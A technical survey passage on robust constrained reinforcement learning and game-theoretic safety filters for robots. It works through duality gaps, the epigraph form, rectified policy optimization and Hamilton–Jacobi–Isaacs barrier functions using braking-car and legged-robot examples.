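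In an r-rectangular set, nature chooses r distributions over next states, and every transition is a fixed weighted mix of them, so transitions that share a distribution vary together. Grand-Clément shows that rectangularity is close to the minimum structure that dynamic programming requires.

### Two worst cases in one problem

A robust constrained MDP judges reward and cost separately, each under its own worst dynamics:

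$$\max_\pi\,\min_{P\in\mathcal P}V_r(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal P}V_c(\pi,P)\le\kappa$$

The dynamics P that minimize the reward may differ from those that maximize the cost. On thick carpet, the corridor robot moves slowly and earns little reward, but it rarely slides into a wall. On polished stone, it earns more reward but slides more often. The designer wants the reward guarantee to hold on carpet and the cost limit to hold on stone.

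The ordinary Lagrangian method works because a weighted sum of reward and cost is a single value function. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, explain why this fails under uncertain dynamics. The reward and cost terms use different transition functions, so their sum is not a policy's value in any single environment. The standard proof that the Lagrangian and constrained problems have the same solution therefore no longer applies. Dynamic programming can also fail once there are constraints, and the linear programs that solve ordinary CMDPs require a convexity that the robust problem lacks.

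### A counterexample with two states

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state problem in which the method itself fails, not just the proof. Translated to the corridor example, the robot is either driving, which earns 1 per step, or at a station that cleans its sensors, which earns nothing. After one step at the station it always returns to driving. While driving, it can carry on or try to enter the station, and an attempt fails with probability p, which lies somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The discount factor is 0.5.

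The constraint sets a minimum amount of cleaning, which is equivalent to a maximum cost with the sign reversed. Ma and colleagues set the minimum to 1, but no policy can meet it, because even a robot that always tries to enter the station can guarantee only 2/9. The numbers below come from their formulas with a minimum of 0.1.

Let x be the probability that the robot tries to enter the station in a driving step. Its worst-case return and worst-case cleaning time, both discounted, are

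$$V_r(x)=\frac{1}{0.5+0.1875\,x},\qquad V_g(x)=\frac{0.125\,x}{0.5+0.0625\,x}$$

The return is lowest when p is 0.25, because easy entry keeps the robot away from driving. Cleaning time is lowest when p is 0.75. Solving V<sub>g</sub>(x) = 0.1 gives x = 8/19 (about 0.42) and a return of 19/11 (about 1.727), the highest that any feasible policy can guarantee.

A method with a single adversary would miss this. At every step the robot is either driving or being cleaned, so for any fixed p the return and the cleaning time add up to 2. If the adversary picks one p to minimize the sum of return and λ times cleaning time, its choice has no effect at λ = 1, and the method would give a value of 2 − 0.1 = 1.9. The robot could earn 1.9 if it knew p, but no policy can guarantee that much otherwise.

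With a separate worst case for each term, the Lagrangian score is V<sub>r</sub>(x) + λ(V<sub>g</sub>(x) − 0.1). Each λ gives a maximum score over x, and the dual value is the smallest of these maxima, reached at λ = 27/11 ≈ 2.45.

| Behaviour | Worst-case return | Worst-case cleaning | Score at λ = 27/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never try to enter | 2.000 | 0 | 1.755 |
| Try with probability 8/19 in each step | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.727 |
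| Try with probability 0.45 in each step | 1.711 | 0.107 | 1.727 |
| Always try to enter | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

The dual value is 1.755, which exceeds the best guaranteed return by a duality gap of 0.027. The gap is small, but the Lagrangian method also selects the wrong policies. When λ is below 27/11, the highest-scoring policy never cleans the robot's sensors, and when λ is above 27/11, the highest-scoring policy always tries to clean them. No value of λ gives the best feasible policy the highest score, and at 27/11, where the other two policies tie, its score is almost the lowest of all.

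### Choosing a policy once per run

Suppose the robot randomly picks one of two policies at the start of each run, either never entering the station (probability 0.55) or always trying to enter it (probability 0.45). The average cleaning time is 0.45 × 2/9 = 0.1, so the constraint holds. The average return is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 16/11 ≈ 1.755, which equals the dual value. Adding such mixtures to the permitted policies therefore closes the gap. If the robot instead chooses again at every step, trying to enter with the same probability of 0.45, its return is only 1.711.

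Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) use this class of policies in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*. Their robot draws one deterministic policy at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. They define the worst-case value of the mixture as the average of its members' worst-case values. This makes the value linear in the probabilities of drawing each policy, and strong duality then holds under Slater's condition, which requires that some policy meets the constraints with some margin. This is consistent with the result of Ma and colleagues, because their policies randomize separately in each state.

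Under their definition, nature picks the dynamics after seeing the draw. An opponent that had to pick before the draw could do at most as much harm, so a mixture that is safe under this definition is also safe against that weaker opponent. In the station example, both versions give the same values because p does not affect a robot that never tries to enter.

A mixture meets the constraint only on average over runs, and here 55% of runs include no cleaning. The return is 1.6% higher than for a robot that tries to enter the station in every run, but that gain is probably too small to justify using a mixture when the constraint is meant to prevent damage.

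Duality also doesn't make the problem computationally easy. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a repeated game in which one player adjusts λ and the other answers with the policy that has the highest Lagrangian score. Finding that policy is the hard part. In standard problems, an algorithm can pick the best action in each state from current value estimates, but they prove that no such greedy procedure works for general uncertainty sets.

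They found an efficient solution for R-contamination sets. A simple case shows why these are easier. Suppose reward and cleaning time are never negative, and the robot can break down permanently, after which it collects neither. A breakdown is then the worst case for both quantities, so a single adversary is enough. The problem becomes an ordinary constrained problem with the discount factor (1 − R)γ. With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.05, this factor is about 0.94, and the effective horizon, 1/(1 − discount factor), shrinks from 100 steps to about 17.

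### Searching for the highest achievable return

Another approach drops the multiplier and asks whether a given return is achievable. For a target b, define the smallest possible worst shortfall as

$$\Delta(b)=\min_\pi\max\Big\{\,b-\min_{P}V_r(\pi,P),\;\;\max_{P}V_c(\pi,P)-\kappa\Big\}$$

If Δ(b) is zero or negative, some policy meets the cost limit and guarantees a return of b. The highest such b is the optimal value of the original problem, with no duality gap. In optimization, this reformulation is called the epigraph form.

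Because Δ(b) never decreases as the target rises, Kitamura and colleagues (2024) find the highest achievable target by binary search, which halves the remaining interval with each test. In the station example, returns lie between 0 and 2. Targets of 1 and 1.5 are achievable, but 1.75 is not, since every policy misses either the return or the cleaning time by at least 0.0065. The next test is at 1.625, and after seven tests in total, the answer is known to lie between 1.719 and 1.734.

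The paper also argued that policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps, can get stuck when optimizing the Lagrangian, even when duality holds. In an example with two possible models, a small change of policy lowers the objective cost in one model and raises the constraint cost in the other by the same amount. The two gradients cancel, although a very different policy would be better on balance. The loss can be as large as 3γ/(16(1 − γ)), which is about 1.7 for γ = 0.9, when no total cost exceeds 10. According to the paper, the epigraph form avoids this cancellation because it follows only the gradient of whichever term is currently worst.

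From this, the 2024 paper derived a guarantee that the method finds a policy within ε of the optimum after about ε<sup>−4</sup> evaluations. The authors have since withdrawn it because their proof replaced a minimum over a set of points with a minimum over everything between them, which can change the answer. For example, suppose we choose y to keep xy small, and an opponent then picks x between −1 and 1 to make it large. The lowest value we can guarantee is 1 if y must be −1 or 1, but 0 if y can also take any value between them.

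The 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues shows that the error cannot be fixed. It describes a robust MDP with three states, two possible models and a discount factor of 0.9. Always choosing one action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, while always choosing the other has a worst-case cost of 0.1. Yet every small change to the worse policy increases its worst-case cost, because changes that lower the cost under one model raise it under the other. Gradient descent that starts at this policy therefore stays near it if the steps are small enough.

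No other algorithm can fully avoid the difficulty, because the same paper proves that finding a near-optimal policy for a robust constrained MDP is NP-hard even if the uncertainty set is finite and (s,a)-rectangular. Even deciding whether any policy satisfies all the constraints is NP-hard. This second result requires several constraints. With only one, a designer can minimize its worst-case cost alone by solving an ordinary rectangular robust MDP, then compare the result with the threshold.

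Gradient descent works for robust MDPs in which every policy has a unique worst-case transition function, or in which one worst-case transition function is the worst for every action at once. (s,a)-rectangular problems without constraints meet the second condition. The ε<sup>−4</sup> rate holds under either condition, but the proof's bound on the number of gradient steps also grows with (1 − γ)<sup>−18</sup>, which is 10<sup>18</sup> for γ = 0.9.

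The epigraph form and the binary search remain valid after the erratum, provided that another method solves the inner problem accurately. The experimental results also still hold. On randomly generated problems with five constraints, the epigraph method found low-cost policies that met the constraints in all three settings, while the Lagrangian method failed to do so in some of them.

*Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) objects that, in practice, binary search needs many samples and fails when the value estimates are noisy. The surviving theorem covers errors that stay below a fixed bound, but an estimate from random runs can occasionally be far off. If that happens in the test of b = 1, the search permanently discards every return above 1.

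### Rectified policy optimization

Ma and colleagues avoid both the multiplier and the binary search. Their method, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), keeps a running target d<sub>0</sub> for the return and a tolerance δ. In each round it estimates the worst-case return and the worst-case value of every constraint, and then does one of three things:

- If the policy misses a constraint by more than δ, RRPO updates the policy to improve that constraint.
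- If the constraints hold but the return is more than δ below d<sub>0</sub>, it updates the policy to improve the return.
- If everything is within tolerance, it saves the policy and sets d<sub>0</sub> to its return.

As printed, the last case changes the target but not the policy, so the algorithm would stop improving the policy once it reached this case. RRPO modifies an earlier method, CRPO, which improves the return whenever the constraints hold. An implementation of RRPO presumably needs a similar step.

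The convergence proof makes three assumptions. The value estimates must be accurate, every policy must visit every state with at least some minimum probability under its worst-case dynamics, and the uncertainty set must have a limited diameter c. The diameter is the largest total variation distance between two models in the set for any state and action. After T rounds, the expected loss of return compared with the best feasible policy is

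$$O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\Big)+O(c)$$

and the output policy misses each constraint by at most δ, which has the same form. The part that depends on T means that an error of ε takes about ε<sup>−2</sup> rounds. With about ε<sup>−2</sup> samples per round to estimate the values, the total is ε<sup>−4</sup> samples.

The guarantee is useful only when there is hardly any uncertainty, because the term that depends on the diameter c does not shrink with more training. In the proof, this term equals 2ℓc/(1 − γ)², where ℓ measures how strongly a change in the dynamics affects which states the robot visits. With ℓ = 1, γ = 0.99 and c = 0.01, it is 200, twice the largest possible return when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 1 would require c = 0.00005. In the station example, where c = 0.5, the term is 4 with ℓ = 1, although no return exceeds 2 and the required cleaning time is 0.1.

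The first version of the paper lacked this term. Ma and colleagues added it after a public review discussion revealed a mistake, and they thank Ghosh and Kitamura, who helped prove the hardness result, for their comments. The remaining error is consistent with that result, which shows that no polynomial-time method for the general problem can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero unless P = NP.

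Ma and colleagues also concede that plain CRPO, which ignores uncertainty, should have an error bound of the same order. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer RRPO, and the evidence for it comes from experiments. In a grid world with a short path past hazards and a longer safe one, CRPO, which was trained without slipping, took the short path, while RRPO learned the long one. In a simulated car climbing a hill under a speed limit, both methods learned to reach the goal under normal gravity, but RRPO had a much lower constraint cost when gravity rose from 0.0025 to 0.003. On a running robot with an energy limit, RRPO earned more reward than a robust Lagrangian method while staying within the limit.

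### Learning against an opponent policy

The uncertainty sets above describe what the environment might be like. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, instead model whoever or whatever else acts in it. Their example is a car merging into a busy lane, where other drivers may block an aggressive merge or speed up when the car hesitates. The next state depends on the agent's action a, the opponent's action ā and random noise ω:

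$$s_{h+1}=f(s_h,a_h,\bar a_h)+\omega_h$$

A robust MDP also takes its worst case after the policy is fixed, so Ganguly and colleagues overstate the difference when they argue that a fixed uncertainty set can't represent an opponent that responds to the agent's policy. Each opponent policy in their model picks one action per state, which gives one transition function, and together these functions form an s-rectangular set. Grand-Clément likewise relates s-rectangular problems to games in which both players move at the same time. The more important difference is that Ganguly and colleagues don't assume f is known.

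The two worst cases differ here too, since the opponent that most reduces the reward need not be the one that most endangers the constraint. Ganguly and colleagues replace the multiplier with a one-sided penalty:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\bar\pi}\Big[J_r(\pi,\bar\pi)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;b-J_u(\pi,\bar\pi)\big)\Big]$$

J<sub>r</sub> is the expected reward, J<sub>u</sub> is a quantity that must be at least b, and λ is fixed at a high value. If a policy satisfies the constraint against every opponent, the penalty is zero and the score is the policy's worst-case reward. If some opponent can push J<sub>u</sub> below b, the policy is penalized in proportion to the shortfall.

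The station example, with nature choosing p as the opponent, shows how the one-sided penalty differs from the Lagrangian. With the Lagrangian, a large multiplier λ made the robot try to enter the station all the time, because extra cleaning kept raising the score. With the one-sided penalty, cleaning beyond 0.1 adds nothing to the score, and the best policy stays near x = 8/19. But this policy falls slightly short of the required 0.1, with a guaranteed cleaning time of about 0.0945 at λ = 30 and 0.0983 at λ = 100. The shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ and disappears only as λ goes to infinity.

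The algorithm, RHC-UCRL, learns f from experience and estimates the error in what it has learned. Before each episode, it considers all dynamics within the error margin. It picks the agent's policy under the dynamics most favourable to the agent, which encourages exploration, and the opponent's policy under the least favourable. Both policies then run for an episode in the real system, and the new data narrow the margin. Because the learner has to control the opponent's actions, this training suits a simulator better than a real road.

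The theorem assumes that f, the policies, the rewards and the error estimates all change smoothly, and that the true dynamics stay within the margin with high probability. For T episodes of H steps, the regret is the total worst-case loss compared with the best policy, and its bound is

$$R_T=O\Big(L\,\beta_T^{H}\,C^{H}H^{1.5}\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T}\Big)$$

Here β<sub>T</sub> scales the error margin, Γ<sub>T</sub> measures how hard the dynamics are to learn, and L and C depend on the smoothness constants. The bound on total violation has nearly the same form. If β<sub>T</sub> and Γ<sub>T</sub> grow slowly enough, the average violation per episode tends to zero.

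Both bounds grow exponentially with episode length. C is at least one plus the smoothness constant of f, so it is at least 2 if a change in the state can carry over in full to the next step. With C = 2, C<sup>H</sup> is about 1,000 for 10 steps and more than 10<sup>150</sup> for 500 steps, the maximum in CartPole, one of the two test tasks. At that length, the bound would become informative only after roughly 10<sup>300</sup> episodes. The unconstrained algorithm that RHC-UCRL builds on has the same exponential factor.

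The violation bound is also weaker than the regret bound in one respect. Regret compares policies under their worst opponents, but the violation total counts only shortfalls against the opponents the algorithm picked. If it picks a weak opponent, the total can be low even for a policy that would violate the constraint against a stronger opponent.

In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the opponent disturbed the velocities and the constraint limited how far the cart strayed from the centre. RHC-UCRL stayed under the cost threshold of 30 and earned close to the maximum reward, while the unconstrained algorithm exceeded the threshold from about episode 1,000 onwards. On a pendulum task, RHC-UCRL again stayed within its limit but earned less reward than the unconstrained algorithm. The tests compared only these two algorithms, so they show that the penalty has an effect, but not that it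 works better than RRPO or the epigraph method.

Ganguly and colleagues describe their work as, to their knowledge, the first on safety-constrained reinforcement learning under explicit adversarial dynamics, which is true only if the claim is read narrowly. Liu and colleagues had already trained constrained policies against an adaptive attacker in 2022, although that attacker changed the observations and not the dynamics. Control engineers have also long treated safety as a game against a disturbance, though they usually require a limit to hold in every state instead of limiting the expected total.

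## Safe control as a game against a disturbance

Control engineers define a set of failure states, such as every position in which a robot touches a wall, instead of limiting an expected cost. The controller must always keep the system out of that set while the disturbance pushes the system towards it. Engineers call the theory of this game Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs reachability, partly after Rufus Isaacs, who studied such games in the 1950s.

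### The safety value and the safe set

Let f(x, u, d) be the next state if the system is in state x, the controller applies action u and the disturbance is d. The margin g(x) measures how far a state is from failure, and is negative only in failure states. For a car driving towards a wall, g can be the distance to the wall. The safety value V then satisfies the Isaacs equation:

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\;\max_{u}\min_{d}V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}$$

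*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes V as the smallest margin that the controller can maintain at all times under the worst disturbance. The equation resembles the Bellman equation, but it takes a minimum instead of adding up rewards, so a long stretch of safe driving can't compensate for one crash.

Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s². It needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. Now add a disturbance of up to 1 m/s² against the brakes, such as a tailwind or a slight downhill slope. In the worst case the car slows by only 4 m/s², and it needs 10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 metres. At distance x from the wall and speed v, the safety value is

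$$V(x,v)=x-\frac{v^2}{8}$$

At 15 metres the value is 2.5, so a driver who brakes at once will stop at least 2.5 metres from the wall. At 12 metres the value is −0.5, so the worst disturbance can make the car crash even if the driver brakes at once.

The safe set contains the states where V is zero or positive. In this example, those are the states with at least v²/8 metres of room, which is 12.5 metres at 10 m/s and 50 metres at 20 m/s.

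### Who moves first

In the Isaacs equation, the maximum over u comes before the minimum over d, so the controller commits to an action and the disturbance responds to it. This order makes no difference for the car, because the worst push is always towards the wall.

The order of moves matters if the worst disturbance depends on the action. Suppose the corridor robot meets a trolley and has to pass it on the left or the right. If the trolley moves first, the robot can take the free side, and the value is positive. If the robot moves first, the trolley can block whichever side the robot chose, and the value is negative. A robot that chose by tossing a coin might get past half the time, like the agent in the friend-and-foe rooms, but the state would still be outside the safe set, which contains only states from which the robot never fails.

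In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022) stress the same order for whole policies. A state is safe only if a single control policy works against every disturbance policy. Having a different control policy for each disturbance policy isn't enough, because the controller doesn't know in advance which one it will face.

This order lets the disturbance respond to the controller's chosen action. That is a conservative assumption for a natural disturbance such as wind, which doesn't depend on that action, but it may be realistic for an attacker who can read the controller's commands.

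### Safety filters and barrier functions

A safety filter works with any task policy and checks each action before the system carries it out. The simplest kind, a least-restrictive filter, allows an action if the next state will be in the safe set under every allowed disturbance. Otherwise, it substitutes a fallback action that maximizes the worst-case value.

Suppose the car is 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, and the task policy would coast. The filter checks every 0.1 seconds. Coasting for one step lowers the value from 2.5 to 1.24 if the disturbance pushes at full strength, so the filter allows it. A second such step would lower the value to −0.03, so the filter brakes fully instead. This rule makes the filter intervene as late as possible, and therefore abruptly. A filter can also switch rapidly between the task policy and the fallback, which engineers call chattering.

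Control barrier functions (CBFs) make the intervention gradual. A barrier function h is negative in every failure state. In its robust form, it must also satisfy the following condition: wherever h is at least zero, some action u guarantees that

$$\min_{d}\,h\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\;\ge\;\beta\big(h(x)\big)$$

Here β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 that sets how much of the current value must remain after one step. Of the actions that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the action the task policy proposed. Since h never falls below zero, the system never reaches a failure state.

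With h = V and β(r) = 0.9r, the car may lose at most a tenth of its safety value per step. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s, the filter begins to brake about 25 metres from the wall. If the car is still at that speed closer to the wall, the filter requires 2 m/s² of braking at 20 metres and 4 m/s² at 15 metres.

Engineers often design barrier functions by hand, or add a fixed allowance for the worst disturbance. The result may be valid but protect only part of the true safe set. Oh and colleagues prove that the exact safety value V is a robust barrier function for every β with β(r) ≤ r. This holds because the best action in a safe state keeps V from falling, whatever the disturbance, and the barrier condition never requires more than that. A filter based on V can therefore intervene smoothly without giving up any of the safe set.

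### The limits of exact computation

V has a simple formula for the car, but for most systems engineers have to compute it on a grid that covers all states. Hsu and colleagues did this for a model race car with five state variables: two for position, and one each for speed, heading and steering angle. Their grid had about 91 million points, or roughly 39 per variable, and took 0.7 gigabytes. A sixth variable at the same resolution would raise this to 27 gigabytes, and a seventh to about a terabyte.

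*Safety with Agency* (2025) puts the practical limit at about six continuous state variables, which is too few for its simulated racing cars. A four-legged robot typically needs 36, for the position and motion of its body and twelve joints. A grid with 39 points per variable would then have more than 10<sup>57</sup> entries.

### ISAACS and the asymmetry between the players

ISAACS, short for Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety, replaces the grid with three neural networks. One chooses the control actions, one chooses the disturbance, and a critic estimates the value of a state when both have acted. In each simulated episode, the controller tries to stay out of the failure set and the disturbance tries to force it in. The critic learns from the target

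$$y=(1-\gamma)\,g(x')+\gamma\min\big\{g(x'),\,Q(x',u',d')\big\}$$

where x′ is the next state, u′ and d′ are the two players' next choices, and Q is the critic's estimate. As γ approaches 1, this becomes the original game. Hsu and colleagues update the disturbance more often than the controller, so that it can respond to the current controller as the move order requires. They also keep a leaderboard of earlier disturbance policies and draw opponents from it, which discourages the controller from adapting to only the latest one.

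Errors in the two networks have different consequences. A poor controller may fail from a state that a better one could handle. If the filter knows this, it only becomes more cautious. A poor disturbance network can miss the push that causes a crash, and the filter may then approve a dangerous action. Hsu and colleagues therefore use the learned controller to propose a fallback plan, but they don't rely on the learned disturbance to check it. The filter works in four steps:

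1. It simulates the proposed action without any disturbance, followed by H steps of the learned safety policy.
2. It computes a simple feedback rule that steers the car back towards this path after a push.
3. It computes a set that contains every state the car could reach at each step under any allowed disturbance.
4. It approves the action if none of these sets touches a failure state and the corrections stay within the limits of the controls. Otherwise the car follows the last plan that passed.

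A plan that passes the check guarantees safety for H + 1 steps, which is 5.1 seconds when H = 50 and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. The guarantee extends indefinitely if the check also requires the plan to end in a region where a known controller can keep the car safe forever.

On the race car, Hsu and colleagues could compare the networks with the exact solution. The learned controller lost to the exact worst-case disturbance from 10.4% of the states that were truly safe. Of the states from which it lost, simulations with the learned disturbance wrongly classed 12% as safe, which is a dangerous error.

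They then ran three filters against the exact worst-case disturbance. The filter that checked all disturbances kept the car safe in 100% of runs with a 50-step horizon. A filter that simulated only the learned opponent reached 99%, and one that used only the sign of the critic's estimate reached 94%. Adding a small safety threshold also raised the last filter to 100%, but the threshold needed tuning and came without a proof.

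Hsu and colleagues tested only starting states from which the learned safety policy could already withstand the exact disturbance, so the 100% doesn't apply to every safe state. The proof also needs a bound on the error from approximating the car's motion as linear. In the experiments, they allowed for this error by enlarging the disturbance bound by 5%.

### Gameplay filters on walking robots

Computing every reachable state is hard for a legged robot, so *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) instead simulates a single future against a learned disturbance. The controller and disturbance are trained much as in ISAACS, and the disturbance is a force of 50 newtons on the robot's body. Before accepting the task policy's action, the filter simulates the robot taking that action and then following the safety policy while the learned disturbance pushes it. The filter accepts the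 action only if the robot reaches a stable stance without falling.

Requiring the robot to reach a stable stance helps the filter catch falls that would happen after a short simulation ends. With a horizon of only ten steps, a robot that has already lost its balance may not have time to fall. In simulation, filters that only checked for falls caused more failures at short horizons than using no filter. The filter that required a stable stance had no failures at any horizon tested, though it intervened more often at short ones.

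A person tugged a physical Ghost Robotics S40 robot while it walked. The robot stayed upright in 7 of 10 runs with the gameplay filter, 4 of 10 with a filter based on the critic's value, and none without a filter. The weakest tug that brought it down was 52.7 newtons with the gameplay filter, just above the training bound, and 40 newtons with the value-based filter. On uneven ground, which the training didn't include, it stayed upright in all 10 runs with the gameplay filter, 5 of 10 with the value-based filter, and 5 of 10 without a filter.

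The advantage was smaller on a Unitree Go2. The gameplay filter kept it upright in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 7 for the manufacturer's walking controller. Both kept it upright in all five runs in which the tugs stayed below 50 newtons. Nguyen and colleagues caution that these comparisons are rough because nobody can repeat tugs exactly.

They also trained a new attacker against each finished controller in simulation, then tested every controller against every attacker from the same 1,000 starting states. The table shows the share of runs without a fall.

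| Controller | Attacker trained against it | Worst of the four attackers | Random pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Value-based filter | 44% | 10% | 86% |
| Gameplay filter | 3% | 3% | 84% |
| Learned safety policy alone | 37% | 17% | 88% |

All three safety methods looked robust against random pushes, but an attacker trained against the gameplay filter made the robot fall in 97% of runs with that filter. The same attacker was also the most effective against the other two methods, and Nguyen and colleagues infer that training against a robust filter made it stronger. The value-based filter's 44% against its own attacker was therefore too optimistic. Against the strongest attacker, the gameplay filter did worst of the three methods, although it did better than the value-based filter on the physical robot. Some starting states may be hopeless for any controller, but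 they can't explain all of the gameplay filter's failures, because the safety policy alone survived from 17% of starting states against the same attacker.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the learned opponent may not be the worst case, and advise against relying on the filter alone in a system where failure would be catastrophic. *MAGICS* (2024) addresses one gap in the theory by proving that a modified version of this training converges locally. At the solution it reaches, small changes to the disturbance policy don't make it more harmful, but a very different policy might be. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses this training for robots that compete in a touchdown game, where each observation has 62 numbers and each action has 12.

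### Barrier filters from learned values

Oh and colleagues' proof about barrier functions requires the exact safety value, but they also built a learned version for systems without usable equations. Its critic takes the state, the action and the disturbance as inputs, so the filter can evaluate an action without a formula for f. A disturbance network takes the proposed action as input and predicts the most harmful disturbance. They train it against controllers from several training runs, because the filter may choose actions that the final controller would never take.

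The guarantee for the learned version is only local. If the predicted push is worse than the push from any slightly different disturbance network, an action that is safe against the predicted push is also safe against the others. The guarantee doesn't cover pushes that none of those networks would produce.

Hand-made barriers can rule out many states that are safe. In one example, a motor must keep a pendulum within 60 degrees of upright despite a limited disturbance. A direct calculation from the equations of motion shows that the pendulum can pass through upright at up to about 3.0 radians per second and still stop in time. Oh and colleagues derived a valid barrier by hand that permits about 1.0 radians per second at upright, and a heuristic barrier from earlier work permits 0.5. The learned function recovered nearly the whole safe set.

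All three filters kept the pendulum safe in 20 runs each, even though the heuristic barrier wasn't valid with this motor's torque limit. Passing the test therefore didn't show that a barrier was valid.

On a simulated Go2 with pushes of up to 50 newtons, the learned barrier filter kept the robot from falling in all 50 trials, compared with 38% of trials for the least-restrictive filter and 16% for the task policy alone. The least-restrictive filter intervened at the last moment, when small errors in the learned value mattered most, and its chattering often kept the robot from moving forward. The barrier filter also changed the task policy's actions much less than the least-restrictive filter did.

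However, the barrier filter predicted pushes with the same network that pushed the robot in these trials, so it could in effect predict each push. An attacker trained against the finished filter, as in Nguyen and colleagues' stress test, would be a harder test. Even against this one opponent, 50 trials without a fall are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

Two other projects tested learned safety values on physical model cars. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trained its networks against sideways drift and weakened controls. The resulting safety margin also covered modelling errors and a delay of about 50 milliseconds on a new track. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) verified the learned value before using it as a safety filter. A small race car with this filter avoided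 collisions in five test runs with randomly placed obstacles.

### Limiting the total effort of the disturbance

All of these methods bound the disturbance at each moment, so the imagined opponent can push at full strength forever. So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, consider this too pessimistic when disturbances are strong but brief. They measure the safety of a state by the least total effort with which a disturbance could cause failure:

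$$J(x)=\min_{d}\int_0^T \ell(d_t)\,dt$$

T is the moment of failure, ℓ is the rate of effort, and the system follows a fixed fallback policy throughout. The name stands for least-effort adversarial potential.

In the braking example, suppose a gust with a strength of 5 m/s² cancels the brakes completely for 0.2 seconds. Its total effort is 5 × 0.2 = 1 m/s. A filter with a bound on strength at each moment must allow for a gust that never ends, in which case the car never stops and no distance is safe. If the total effort can't exceed 1 m/s, the worst disturbance is a sudden jump in speed from 10 to 11 m/s, and the car needs 11² / 10 = 12.1 metres to stop.

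So and colleagues prove that a simple switching rule is safe if the disturbance's total effort stays below a budget D. The task policy acts while the safety margin J is above D, and the fallback policy acts otherwise. A steady breeze would eventually exceed any fixed budget, but the proof needs a weaker condition than the theorem states, because only the effort since the system last had a margin of D has to stay below the budget. A robot that keeps recovering its margin therefore stays protected.

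The guarantee covers the exact J, but the experiments use a learned estimate. An adversary network first learns to cause failure with as little effort as possible. The fallback policy then learns, in undisturbed runs, to avoid states from which failure would be easy to cause. Finally, the adversary trains again, this time against the trained fallback policy, and So and colleagues estimate J from the result. They haven't proved that this procedure converges, though one round of training was enough in all their experiments.

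In one simulation, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s crossed a crowd of five agents that normally moved at 0.9 m/s, while an adversary briefly pushed agents towards the robot. LEAP-CBF combined safety and task completion better than any version of an ISAACS-based filter. With a small disturbance bound, the ISAACS-based filter allowed too many collisions, and with a large one it often stopped the robot from reaching the finish line.

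In another simulation, six agents swapped places with an actuator delay that wasn't present in training. LEAP-CBF performed best, although the ISAACS-based filter was competitive at moderate delays. In a hardware test, So and colleagues had a Go2 walk between waypoints while a small drone turned towards it at random. LEAP-CBF again performed best, followed by the ISAACS-based filter.

The crowd test favours LEAP-CBF because its brief pushes suit a limit on total effort. A bound on the disturbance at each moment would better suit a constant slope or a worn brake pad.

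### Separate opponents for safety and performance

The worst disturbance for performance can differ from the worst one for safety, as with carpet and polished stone in the corridor. In the braking example, a headwind of 1 m/s² slows the car but shortens its stopping distance from 10 to 8.3 metres. A policy trained only against headwinds would learn to allow only 8.3 metres for stopping, although it needs 12.5 metres in a tailwind.

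Li and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, therefore use two adversaries. The safety adversary tries to force a violation, and the performance adversary tries to lower the return. Each has its own opponent: a safety policy that tries to stay within the constraints, and a task policy that tries to earn as much reward as possible. The task policy solves

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu}\,J_r(\pi,\mu)\quad\text{subject to staying in the robust safe set}$$

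where μ is the performance adversary and J<sub>r</sub> is the return. The safety policy and its adversary determine the robust safe set, which contains the states from which the constraints can hold whatever the disturbance does.

The two problems depend on each other. A high return is of little use in a state from which the robot can't stay safe, and the learner doesn't know which states those are until it has found a good safety policy. Li and colleagues alternate between improving the two policies and prove that this converges when the updates are exact. Their dually robust actor-critic approximates these updates with neural networks. In simulated tests, it combined high return with safety without an adversary, against the safety adversary and against the performance adversary.

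Here the task policy learns which states to avoid and can plan its route around them, whereas a filter added to a finished policy only corrects the policy's actions as they come. However, engineers can reuse an added filter for a new task without retraining it.

### Are safety filters too cautious?

The objection that worst-case design is too cautious also applies to safety filters. In the car example, raising the disturbance bound from 1 to 3 m/s² doubles the required distance from 12.5 to 25 metres, and raising it to 4 m/s² doubles the distance again. Filters also slowed the physical robots. On uneven ground, the S40 took an average of 41 seconds to reach its goal with the gameplay filter, compared with 16 seconds in the five runs it completed without one.

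Nguyen and colleagues reply that "worst case" means the worst case in a specified set, so a robot's caution depends on what its designers include in that set. They compare this with elevators, which engineers certify for every load up to a stated limit, not just 95% of them. If a robot is too cautious, its designers can choose a smaller set. This answers the objection in principle, but the difficulty is then in choosing the set.

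Some caution comes from the method rather than the bound on the disturbance, and better methods can remove it. The hand-made pendulum barriers ruled out speeds that were safe under the same disturbance. A limit on the disturbance's total effort can allow for a strong gust without assuming that it never ends.

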